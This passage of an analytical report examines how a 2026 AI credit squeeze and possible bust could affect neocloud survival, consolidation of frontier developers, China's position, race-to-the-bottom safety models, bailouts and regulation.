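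Lenders put pressure on the weakest companies first. On October 25, 2026, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centers. *Elon Musk warns more than 200 AI cloud companies face 'guppy-level death'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that he predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" for more than 200 neoclouds. SpaceX had just borrowed $40 billion to buy chips. MarketWatch's *Musk says SpaceX landed a $40 billion debt deal* (2026) reports that Musk credited the loan to the company's varied businesses and good credit rating.

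Musk has an interest in this view, because SpaceX rents out chips in competition with the neoclouds. SpaceX also depends heavily on AI. Its AI division brought in $7.56 billion of its $14.6 billion revenue in the third quarter, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). The other $7 billion or so, mainly from satellite internet and rockets, was much less than the $19.6 billion SpaceX spent on capital projects that quarter. Anthropic has almost no revenue outside AI, yet the day after Musk's post, banks agreed to finance $63 billion of its chips with Broadcom's support.

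CoreWeave disputes that lenders treat all neoclouds alike, and says they favor companies with signed contracts and reliable customers. At the end of June it had $104 billion of contracted future revenue, $35.6 billion of debt and $5.5 billion of cash. It could still borrow in September, when it took on another $4.2 billion of debt, but by October buyers of its ordinary bonds wanted a yield of at least 15%.

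Chip suppliers also influence which firms survive, since a supplier's backstop can determine whether a customer gets a loan. Broadcom can afford only a limited number of backstops, so it has good reason to save them for the customers most likely to pay. Nvidia has a reason to help weaker customers, because it would lose bargaining power if the only large buyers left were Google and Amazon, which design their own AI chips. Its promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity is consistent with that motive.

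Developers can also lose their staff. OpenAI paid employees $2.6 billion in shares in the third quarter. If the company's value fell by three-quarters, it would have to issue four times as many shares to pay them the same. Richer rivals could then hire them away, as Meta's Mark Zuckerberg tried to do in 2025 when he offered top researchers enormous pay packages. A developer can effectively disappear this way without being sold. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, which had been building its own large models.

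Other developers are bought by richer companies. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Musk already controlled both companies, so the number of independent rivals didn't change, but xAI gained access to SpaceX's income from satellites and rockets.

### Colossus 1 as an example

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis that xAI had built for its Grok models. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* says the deal would give it more than 220,000 additional Nvidia chips within a month. By Epoch AI's estimates, the site had about half as much compute as xAI used at the end of 2025, and a quarter as much as Anthropic did. If nothing else had changed, the deal would have taken Anthropic from about twice xAI's compute to nearly five times.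 But xAI also planned to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what xAI had used before.

SpaceX's prospectus described the deal as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity," according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Musk said training had already moved to Colossus 2. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that the older site combined different types of chips, which made it poorly suited to training Grok but still useful for serving Anthropic's customers. The deal therefore probably reduced xAI's research capacity by less than one would expect from the number of chips. In a bust, though, a developer short of cash might have to rent out chips it still needed for research.

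By the autumn, SpaceX earned most of its AI revenue by renting computing capacity to Anthropic, Google and the start-up Reflection AI, according to KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. At the original price, Anthropic's rent comes to $3.75 billion a quarter, about half of the AI division's revenue. If a developer in this position earned more by renting each new chip to a rival than by using it for its own models, it could gradually stop competing at the frontier without ever deciding to.

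A lease is easier to reverse than a sale, since the original contract let either side leave with 90 days' notice. But it gives the owner power over the tenant. In posts that the programmer Simon Willison collected on his blog, Musk said he agreed to the lease after spending time with senior Anthropic staff and being impressed by them. He also said SpaceX reserved the right to take back the compute, depending on what a customer's AI did. The number of frontier developers could therefore stay the same while some came to depend on a rival's approval.

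### Gartner's forecast for neoclouds

In October, Gartner predicted that more than 80% of neoclouds would "cease independent operations" by 2030 (Gibson, 2026, *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment*). Gartner expects spending on rented AI infrastructure to grow from $66 billion in 2027 to $174 billion in 2030, which it thinks is too slow for most providers to earn back what they paid for today's chips before better ones replace them. It also thinks neoclouds are too similar. "All of them want to be the full-stack. They can't all be," said Gartner analyst Will Sommer (Dina, 2026, *AI infrastructure spending*). A full-stack company sells both its chips and the software and services that run on them.

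The forecast covers mergers and purchases as well as closures, and its 80% figure is a share of companies, not of chips. If there are 200 neoclouds, more than 160 would close or lose their independence, but the remaining few dozen could still own most of the capacity. In June, Gartner (2026) had forecast that neoclouds would win 20% of a $267 billion AI cloud market by 2030, or about $53 billion. Both forecasts could come true if a few large neoclouds took over the rest. But Gartner's outlook became much gloomier over four months in which credit tightened, so the 80% figure may partly reflect market sentiment.

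If neoclouds failed, their chips would probably keep running under new owners. The hyperscalers and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they bought most of the rest, smaller developers would have to rent from companies, most of which have competing models.

### What would keep new rivals coming

Chips could become cheap enough for new developers to rent. At the October rent of $2.74 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations on H100s would cost about $307 million. At 50 cents, roughly the lowest rent at which an owner would keep a chip running, it would cost $56 million. If that run took a tenth of a new developer's research compute, the share that final training runs took at OpenAI in 2024, all of the developer's research compute would cost about $560 million at the lower rent instead of $3.1 billion.

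Compute rents would fall that far only if customers left or the market had far too many chips. Rents stayed high during the credit squeeze of autumn 2026, when it was also hard to raise money. New companies would therefore find cheap compute mainly when they had few customers to sell to.

Researchers who lost their jobs could start some of these companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and former Google DeepMind researchers founded Reflection AI in 2024. But those founders left by choice, when investors were eager to fund AI. In a bust, laid-off researchers would know how to train models but would struggle to pay for large training runs, so they would probably start with specialized products or with research that needs only a few chips.

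Open-weight models would limit how much surviving companies could charge. A downloaded model keeps working after its developer fails, and any cloud company can run it for customers. But training new models takes money, and if the developers of open-weight models cut back too, their models would gradually fall behind, and the strongest companies would face less competition for the hardest work.

### Whether China would gain

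Chinese companies train many of the best open-weight models, and a bust that began in the United States might help them win customers. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) describes how this could happen. American developers, short of money, would raise prices and turn to richer customers and military contracts. Chinese developers, funded by the state as well as private investors, would offer cheaper models to everyone else, especially in developing countries. Those countries would build Chinese AI into their infrastructure, and switching later would be expensive. China has already done something similar with mobile phones, solar power and electric vehicles.

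The argument assumes that language models were reaching a plateau, but time horizons of up to 27 hours have since disproved this. American developers also haven't raised prices in response to tighter credit, and OpenAI has cut its prices. Developers might still raise prices once some rivals have gone.

The largest Chinese companies have income from other businesses, which would give them some protection. But start-ups such as Z.ai and MiniMax depend on investors in Hong Kong, who might also sell AI shares after an American crash. Chatham House itself says China would not escape the shock entirely.

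Chips are a bigger obstacle. Because of export controls, Chinese developers often run short of chips before money, so easier funding alone wouldn't let them train much larger models. A bust might help them get chips if cloud companies outside the United States badly needed customers, or if Nvidia lost American customers and persuaded the US government to allow more sales to China. In December 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, a more capable chip than the H100. But Chatham House points out that this policy could change quickly, and that a bust might lead the United States to tighten controls to protect its lead.

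If American buyers halved their spending on chips for a year, Whitfill and colleagues' model implies that American frontier AI would eventually be delayed by about nine months. Chinese developers could narrow the gap by that much only if they kept their current pace. They would probably slow somewhat too, because they have relied on methods that American companies discovered first. A bust therefore seems more likely to help China sell AI abroad than to give it the most capable models.

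### Why more competitors can mean less caution

Fewer competitors might make AI development safer. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explained why in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest score:

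score = capability − safety

The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows that the leader is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up in capability, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up can win by choosing just under 0.4. That gives it a payoff of almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 for losing, so it takes the risk. To prevent this, the leader lowers its own safety to 0.4. The runner-up would then have to go below 0.2 to win, which is no better than losing. In general:

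leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. The table gives the probability of disaster, calculated from their equations, when enmity is 0.5 and the maximum capability is 2.

| Teams | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
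|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 3 | 0% | 25% | 32% |
| 4 | 0% | 36% | 39% |
| 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this example, both extra teams and extra knowledge make disaster more likely. A team that learns it is only slightly ahead or behind has a stronger reason to cut safety than one that has to guess. If enmity is very low, though, another team can slightly reduce the risk, because the best of a larger group is likely to be more capable and can be more cautious without losing its lead.

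The effect on safety also depends on which developers a bust removes. If all developers know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the runner-up, so it wouldn't change if companies further behind failed. Losing the runner-up would give the leader more room for caution. A credit squeeze could remove a close rival, because OpenAI is both one of the leaders and the American developer that most needs new investors.

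Companies that own parts of one another may race less hard. Google owns a stake in Anthropic and would share in its success, which corresponds to lower enmity in the model. If a bust led developers to pay suppliers in shares, the number of companies might stay the same, but they might have less reason to cut back on safety to beat each other.

### A newer model with numbers for the AI industry

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race that lasts many months, from when AI can automate machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to use for making models more capable. Going slower gives safety researchers more time to learn before the most dangerous stages, but a developer that goes slower than its rivals is less likely to win the main commercial prize.

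A developer accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the risk by enough. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle:

hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of developers, r is how much they discount the future each month, and κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning. π is the prize's share of the total value at stake, with the rest going to developers whether they win or not. The hurdle rises with N because a developer counts only its own share of the danger it creates, which is 1/N, and because each rival is another company it could take the prize from.

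Gan's starting assumptions of three developers, 18 months and a 75% chance of catastrophe come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that three racing developers would spend half their compute on capability research, and set κ to match. The other rows follow from the model.

| Racing developers | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
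|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Going from three developers to two lowers the probability by 22 percentage points, but going from five to four changes nothing because four or five developers already race as fast as the model allows. A rule that set the pace for all three developers would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the probability to 6%. Even in this model, where having fewer competitors helps, two developers still race far faster than they would under such a rule.

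These probabilities illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. The model assumes that each developer's compute stays the same when a rival disappears, but in a real bust the survivors would take over some of the rival's chips. If the two survivors split the third developer's compute equally and still spent 11% on capability research, Gan's equations give a period of about 25 months and a probability of roughly 60%, which removes about a third of the benefit. Gan also cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which the industry's total resources are fixed, and splitting them among more companies still shifts effort toward speed.

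A bust could change the prize as well as the number of developers. If the prize's share of the value at stake fell from half to a quarter, three developers would spend only 8% of their compute on capability research, and the probability would fall to 49%. The probability would rise to 81% if the prize's share rose to three-quarters, or if the advantage of a head start doubled. A general fall in expected AI profits might shrink the prize and slow the race. But if lenders funded only the leader, a small lead would be worth more, and three developers might race harder than before the bust.

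Gan also cites work by Fudenberg and Koh that complicates the earlier finding about knowledge of rivals. In their model of two companies, hidden capabilities make it harder for both to keep to a slower pace. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman studied teams that choose their safety level once, while companies that pace themselves over time need to know that a rival isn't secretly speeding up. If only two developers were left, each would have just one rival to watch, but this would help only if it could see what that rival was doing.

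### Power in one or two companies

Neither race model counts the harm a company could do with AI that worked as intended. *Racing to the Precipice* counts any safe victory as a success for the world, and the developers in Gan's model consider only their own stakes. But if one or two companies controlled the most capable AI, they could decide who could use it, charge very high prices, or use it to gain political influence. Employees who objected would have few other places to do the same work, and governments would have fewer alternatives if a company refused to cooperate.

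A bust could shrink the field to a few firms faster than continued growth would. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept quadrupling their compute while the industry halved its spending in 2027, they would need about 70% of the world's running AI compute by the end of that year. They may not get that much, but a few executives at cloud companies would then decide which developer could get enough chips. Musk made such a decision on a small scale when he approved Anthropic as a tenant.

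With fewer companies, the world would also depend more on each one's safety methods. If only one developer remained, a flaw in its models could affect most users at once, and there would be no other developer that might notice problems it missed.

### Developers close to bankruptcy

A bust could make a developer more reckless before it forces the developer out of the field. Suppose a company owes $50 billion. If it fully tests its next model before release, the company will be worth $40 billion before debts. If it releases the model early, it has a 30% chance of being worth $100 billion and a 70% chance of being worth $10 billion after a serious failure. Early release is worse on average, at $37 billion, but shareholders keep only what is left after the debts, so they would get nothing from full testing and have a 30% chance of $50 billion from early release.

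| Company | Shareholders' average gain from full testing | Shareholders' average gain from early release |
|---|---|---|
| Owes $50 billion, no other assets | $0 | $15 billion |
| Owes $50 billion, has $100 billion of other assets | $90 billion | $87 billion |

The richer company's shareholders prefer full testing because they would bear the losses from a failure, while the nearly bankrupt company's shareholders prefer to gamble because most of the losses would fall on lenders. Economists call this gambling for resurrection, and some insolvent American savings banks did it in the 1980s by making risky loans. Long compute contracts could have the same effect as debt, since a failed developer would leave its suppliers with unpaid bills.

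No leading AI developer has gone bankrupt, so there is little direct evidence of how one would behave in bankruptcy. Lenders and suppliers could demand a say in its decisions, and if it hoped for a buyer, it would have a reason to protect its reputation. It might be unable to afford the largest training runs, but it could still release an existing model with less testing. Doing so would cost less than training a new model and might bring in revenue within weeks.

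The danger would be greatest while companies were still fighting to survive, and it would last longer if suppliers kept a failing developer in business without taking control of it. A quick sale to a richer company would end the danger sooner but leave one fewer independent developer.

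## Whether governments would rescue the industry or regulate it

A government could keep a failing AI developer in business or use the developer's weakness to impose rules the industry has resisted. It could also do both, since lawmakers often attach conditions to public money.

### What public money would keep running

A federal loan guarantee would work like Broadcom's backstop for Anthropic, with the government covering the lenders' losses. It would mainly keep construction going. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, has explained that a guarantee lowers interest rates and raises the share of a project's value that lenders will advance, according to Storyboard18. If lenders would advance 70% of the cost of a data center without a guarantee and 90% with one, a company with $300 million of its own money could build $3 billion of data centers instead of $1 billion.

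Loan guarantees look cheap at first because American budget law counts only their expected cost. If a fifth of $100 billion in guaranteed loans defaulted, and lenders recovered half of what those borrowers owed, the government would lose $10 billion. But in an industry-wide bust, borrowers would tend to default together. If they all did, the government would lose $50 billion at the same recovery rate.

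When a government buys new shares in a company, the company gets cash that it never has to repay and can spend on anything, including salaries and research compute. OpenAI loses money on these running costs, so a share purchase would support its model training more directly than a guarantee on buildings that other companies own.

A government can also promise to buy computing power or AI services for several years, and the supplier can borrow against that promise. At 7% interest, $1 billion a year for five years repays a loan of about $4.1 billion, if other income covers the running costs. These purchases keep chips in use, but they don't pay for new models unless the contract covers them.

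Defense contracts pay for specific military work and keep the teams doing it employed. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The full $200 million would cover OpenAI's cash shortfall for less than two days.

### The dispute over a federal backstop

On November 5, 2025, Friar told a Wall Street Journal interviewer that the federal government could provide a backstop for data center chips. The interviewer asked if she meant a "federal backstop for chip investment," and Friar replied "Exactly," according to a letter to OpenAI from Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. Friar withdrew the suggestion within a day, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers.

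The White House ruled out a bailout before anyone had formally requested one. David Sacks, its adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that "there will be no federal bailout for AI" and that if one of the country's five or more frontier developers failed, others would take its place. Officials said the administration had no plans to consider a backstop, Wingrove reported in *Trump administration rules out AI backstop amid OpenAI uproar*.

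OpenAI had been asking for other kinds of help. In an October 2025 letter, it asked the White House to work with Congress to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, server makers and electrical equipment (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers*, 2025). It also recommended grants and loan guarantees for manufacturers. Altman said this was "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI," according to PYMNTS. Warren disagreed because support for the whole industry would still benefit OpenAI, one of its largest customers for computing power.

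The tax credit could be by far the most expensive of these requests. It would cost the government about $256 billion if it applied to everything Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend on capital projects in 2026. But a company would have to pay the other 65 cents of every dollar itself, so the credit would help rich companies most and do little for one that had run out of money.

Later that month Sacks wrote that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and that "we can't afford to go backwards." Critics took this as a change of position. The next day Sacks repeated that he opposed bailouts and thought none was needed, according to Asianet Newsable. The two statements are compatible. An administration can let one developer fail because customers have alternatives, and still use tax breaks, faster permits or purchases to try to prevent an industry-wide slump. Refusing bailouts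 would leave OpenAI at risk of failure, while the industry-wide measures would mostly help companies that build data centers.

In *Has the bailout of generative AI already begun?*, the critic Gary Marcus suspected that the government had already started to rescue the industry. That week the White House had announced the Genesis Mission, a science program that seemed to involve large government purchases of chips. Marcus couldn't confirm that anyone meant these purchases as a rescue.

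### How the government became a shareholder

The United States already owns part of Intel, a struggling chipmaker. It took about 10% of the company for $8.9 billion in August 2025, as part of a wider policy of turning federal grants into shares. Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026) put the stake's value at about $36 billion by April 2026. The government chose not to buy any of the new shares Intel sold in August 2026, but the company still expanded the sale from $15 billion to $20 billion, according to Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel’s stock sale* (2026). The investment has been successful so far, but the government bought before a boom in chip shares. It did worse with General Motors. Fortune (2025) reports that it put in nearly $50 billion during the 2008 crisis for about 60% of the company and lost roughly $10 billion.

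In June 2026 President Trump said the government might take stakes in AI developers too. "It would be a beautiful thing," he told reporters (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). A month later OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government 5% of its shares. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) valued the stake at $42.6 billion and said a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Altman wanted other developers to contribute as well, so that the public would share in the profits from AI.

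This proposal would not rescue anyone, because OpenAI would receive no cash for the shares. If the government instead bought 5% of the company at its autumn valuation of $1.25 trillion, the $62.5 billion would cover OpenAI's cash shortfall for about a year and a half.

A free stake would still change the government's incentives. In the summer of 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of a new model to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a financial interest in such decisions. If a delay reduced OpenAI's value by 2%, a 5% stake would lose about $850 million. That is trivial in the federal budget, but it might hurt an administration politically if it had promised every household a share of AI profits.

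Other countries might also trust American AI less. Quartz compares this to how the United States doubted the independence of Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, because of its ties to the Chinese government.

### How much private spending a state could replace

The four largest American cloud and internet companies plan to spend about $2 billion a day on capital projects in 2026. The last column of the table shows how many days of that spending each sum would cover. The rows include both old rescues and current programs, and some of the money pays for things other than AI.

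| Public money | Amount | Days of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contracts with four AI developers, 2025 (maximum) | $0.8 billion | Less than 1 |
| US loan to restart a nuclear plant that will power Microsoft's data centers | $1 billion | Less than 1 |
| US grants to quantum computing companies in return for shares, 2026 | $2 billion | 1 |
| China's national AI investment fund, 2025 | $8 billion | 4 |
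| US stake in Intel, 2025 | $9 billion | 4 |
| Joint AI venture of Qatar and the investment firm Brookfield, 2025 | $20 billion | 10 |
| China's third national chip fund, 2024 | $47 billion | 24 |
| US rescue of General Motors | $50 billion | 25 |
| US CHIPS and Science Act, 2022 | $280 billion | 140 |
| US bank rescue, 2008 (amount first authorized) | $700 billion | 350 |

The nuclear plant figure comes from the AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms*, and the quantum computing figure comes from Deutscher's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026).

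A government could therefore rescue a developer much more easily than it could replace the industry's investors. OpenAI's expected cash shortfall for a year is slightly less than the General Motors rescue cost. If the four giants halved their capital expenditure, replacing the missing $365 billion would take a sum equal to more than half of the 2008 bank rescue fund every year.

Even that would restore only a small part of the lost progress. If a government kept chip spending flat for a year when buyers would otherwise halve it, frontier AI would arrive only about two months sooner, by the earlier estimates. Rescuing OpenAI alone would cost much less and might affect the risks more, because it would keep a close rival in the race.

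China's government supplies a larger share of its country's AI investment than the US government does. Bank of America forecast in 2025 that the Chinese government would spend up to $56 billion on AI infrastructure and equipment that year, more than twice as much as the largest Chinese internet companies. This is small next to American private spending, but start-ups such as Z.ai spend so little that Beijing could keep dozens of them in business, even if it couldn't get them enough advanced chips.

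The Gulf states have more money to invest abroad. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, in AI and several other industries. That averages $140 billion a year, about a fifth of what the four American companies spend. But the pledge is not a signed contract, and Gulf funds also want good returns. They were among the investors OpenAI was trying to raise money from in October 2026, when it had to lower its asking price, so they seem to react to a falling market much as private investors do.

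### Whether Washington would pay

Politicians of both parties say they would refuse a bailout. In November 2025, while the White House was ruling one out, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing Democrat, said Congress "should not be entertaining a bailout" if the bubble popped, according to Quartz. *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment* (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argues that Democrats could build a lasting majority by refusing to help AI companies. *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, by the campaign group The People United, asks voters to demand a public pledge from their representatives.

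Promises not to rescue the AI industry may not hold in a crash. On September 29, 2008, the House of Representatives voted down the bank rescue by 228 to 205. The Dow fell 7% that day, and the House passed a revised version four days later. That December, senators blocked a bill to lend money to carmakers, and about a week later President George W. Bush lent the carmakers money from the bank rescue fund.

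AI developers have a weaker claim to rescue than banks did. When a large bank fails, companies may be unable to pay their workers, but if OpenAI failed, most of its customers could move to another developer's model fairly quickly. Governments would have a stronger reason to rescue banks and insurers that had lent heavily to data centers, and might do so while letting the developers fail. Lending for construction could then resume sooner, but OpenAI would still need cash.

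Nobody knows exactly how much of this debt each lender holds. In June 2026 Warren and another Democratic senator, Richard Blumenthal, proposed a law to find out (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren and Blumenthal Introduce the AI Bubble Transparency Act*, 2026). The bill would require the Office of Financial Research, a Treasury office that studies risks to the financial system, to collect data on financial companies' exposure to AI.

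Any rescue would be more dangerous if the government took on losses without taking control. The savings banks that gambled in the 1980s could keep attracting deposits because the government insured those deposits, and government-guaranteed loans could keep a reckless AI developer going in the same way. A government that bought voting shares, or lent money on condition that outsiders test each new model, could reduce this danger. The US government's stake in Intel is a poor model for this because the commerce secretary said the shares would carry no vote.

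### Three predictions about regulation

Remmelt, an activist who wants to restrict AI companies, expects a crash to create an opportunity to do so. Remmelt (2025) argues in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* that developers short of money would struggle to resist an organized campaign, while journalists and the public turned against them. In an earlier discussion, *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, Remmelt suggested that governments should approve models before sale and independent auditors should check the safety tests.

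Remmelt bet money that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. The terms set minimum revenues for OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies had passed them by early 2026, according to a comment on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. The other party asked to be paid. These revenues count against Remmelt's forecast of a crash, but they provide little evidence about what would follow one.

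Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects AI progress to survive a bust but fears that the people who advise governments about it would lose credibility. Most of them earned their reputations by correctly predicting that AI would improve faster than others thought. In *Bubble Politics*, Leicht argues that politicians who saw "the bubble burst" might decide these experts had been wrong all along. He thinks policies against catastrophic risk would suffer most, since they depend on believing in very capable future systems. Populist attacks on AI would become more attractive, because politicians could dismiss serious claims about its effects.

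Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours similarly predicted in 2024 that after a crash, people who had warned loudly about AI might look like alarmists who had fallen for another bubble, and that new policies would be harder to pass for some years. He didn't think this reaction would be rational, since a fall in share prices would only modestly change the case for working on AI safety.

These predictions conflict less than they seem to. Remmelt also expects people to ridicule warnings about powerful AI, and wants artists, environmentalists, workers and others with existing complaints to lead the campaign instead. Leicht expects some of the same groups to gain influence, but thinks their policies would be bad. Remmelt and Leicht disagree mainly about whether rules adopted for other reasons would make advanced AI safer.

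The effect of regulation on frontier AI would depend on the rule. A limit on data centers would reduce the compute available for training, even if its supporters aren't concerned about superintelligence. A ban on using writers' work without permission would make training data more expensive. But a law that made chatbot companies liable for harm to children would do little about a model that a developer used only for its own research. Leicht points out that some of the worst risks come from such internal use, which product rules tend not to cover.

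### What Congress did after earlier busts

The internet bust produced an accounting law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It made chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' accounts, created a regulator for auditors, and stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audited. The House passed it 423 to 3 and the Senate 99 to 0, so Remmelt is right that a bust can leave business unable to block a law. But the votes came more than two years after the Nasdaq began falling, and a month after WorldCom, a phone company, admitted to hiding $3.8 billion of expenses.

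Rules for the technology itself also became looser over the same period. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, asked Congress for an online privacy law, but a new chairman dropped the request in October 2001. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission stopped requiring large phone companies to share most new fiber lines to homes with competitors, partly to encourage the phone companies to build more. A new president and the September 11 attacks had also changed politics, so the bust was only one cause. Still, officials who want to revive investment have a reason to remove rules, and AI companies could make the same argument in 2027.

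The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 came closer to what Remmelt hopes for. It passed 22 months after Lehman Brothers, a large investment bank, failed, and it regulated the products that had done the damage, including mortgages and derivatives. It also created a financial consumer protection agency and the research office that the AI Bubble Transparency Act would use. But banks kept lobbying after it passed. Three years later, regulators had finished only about 40% of the rules it required, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In 2018 Congress exempted many medium-sized banks from the strictest supervision.

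Cryptocurrency companies recovered their influence even faster. After FTX, a large exchange, collapsed in November 2022, regulators sued several of its rivals, but Congress passed no new restrictions. The industry's political funds then spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections. In July 2025 Trump signed a law that much of the industry had wanted, covering stablecoins (tokens tied to the value of the dollar).

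In each case, lawmakers or regulators responded to the harm the bust had exposed. An AI bust would expose bad loans, optimistic accounting and perhaps fraud, so new rules would probably cover lending to data centers and what companies tell investors. Such rules would affect safety only indirectly. For example, Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. This protection has applied to Anthropic's staff since the company listed in November 2026, and could help an employee who believed it had misled investors about a model's dangers.

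Regulation could also come too late. The two acts that followed the internet and housing busts took 22 to 28 months to pass. A law that took as long after the June 2026 peak in chip shares would pass between April and October 2028. By the earlier estimates, AI would probably be able to do month-long tasks by mid-2028, even if the rate of progress halved immediately.

The big technology companies would still have money for lobbying during a bust. Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, as much as it spent on capital projects every hour and a half in the third quarter of 2026. A bust could, however, make politicians less willing to listen to Meta's lobbyists.

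### Whether warnings about AI would lose credibility

People who warned about risky mortgages gained influence after 2008 because the crash proved them right. An AI bust might not do the same for those who warn about AI, because they predicted that the technology would succeed. The closest precedent is the late 1980s, when companies lost interest in expert systems, programs that applied rules written by human specialists. For years afterward, many researchers avoided calling their work "artificial intelligence."

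Expert systems had disappointed their users, though, whereas an AI bust could begin with interest rates or bad loans while the models kept improving. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* assumes that a bubble would mean language models were not on the path to human-level AI, and predicts that people would then see talk about its risks as marketing. That assumption was easier to defend when performance seemed to be improving slowly outside coding. Since then, AI has begun completing 27-hour tasks, and a researcher could show one of those models to a skeptical politician even if its developer had gone bankrupt.

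Chip shares fell by more than a third between June and November 2026, yet AI became a more prominent political issue. The newsletter Transformer found that campaign groups favoring AI safety did well in the midterm elections, while the industry's own groups did poorly. So a large fall in share prices was not enough to discredit warnings about AI. This is a mild test of what Leicht and Todd feared, because AI revenue was still growing and few people had concluded that the technology had failed. A bust that began with customers leaving would be a closer match.

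Leicht's prediction about populism has held up better. In November, voters backed limits on data centers, and candidates from both parties campaigned against AI over jobs and electricity bills. A bust might weaken some of this opposition, since fewer companies would propose new sites and towns short of tax revenue might welcome the remaining proposals. But if utilities had built power lines and plants for data centers that never opened, other customers might have to pay for them, which would give voters a new complaint.

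### The Congress that sits from January 2027

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of their agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Congress can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Trump's approval, but a new law needs his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

The most ambitious proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal department for AI. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the new Congress.

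A bust could help or hurt these bills. With less investment at stake, a ban would cost the economy less, so opponents would find it harder to argue that it threatened growth. But if lawmakers believed that the bust had already stopped progress, a ban would seem unnecessary. In a recession, they might also spend most of their time on jobs and banks. Doubts about AI progress might hurt the narrower ban most, because its supporters have to persuade colleagues that AI could soon improve itself.

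States can act without Congress, and California already requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that threatens to withhold federal money from states over their AI laws. Several Democratic senators have proposed the GUARDRAILS Act to block the order, according to Capitol Releases. The threat would put more pressure on states in a recession, when they collect less tax and depend more on federal money.

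The new Congress would have the most influence if the administration needed its votes for a rescue. Trump could veto a standalone safety bill, but would find it harder to veto one that also contained money to stop a financial crisis. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, told Quartz that he won't approve help for the industry unless "vigorous oversight" is in place first. To use their influence well, lawmakers would need to write the safety conditions before a crash, because in 2008 the House had only four days between rejecting the bank bailout and approving it.

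## Whether safety spending would be cut first

AI developers and private donors pay for most work on AI safety, and governments pay for a small part. In a bust, developers would have less to spend on everything, and the shares that fund many donors' gifts would lose value. Government institutes are funded by taxpayers, so their budgets depend much less on AI share prices.

### Safety work inside developers

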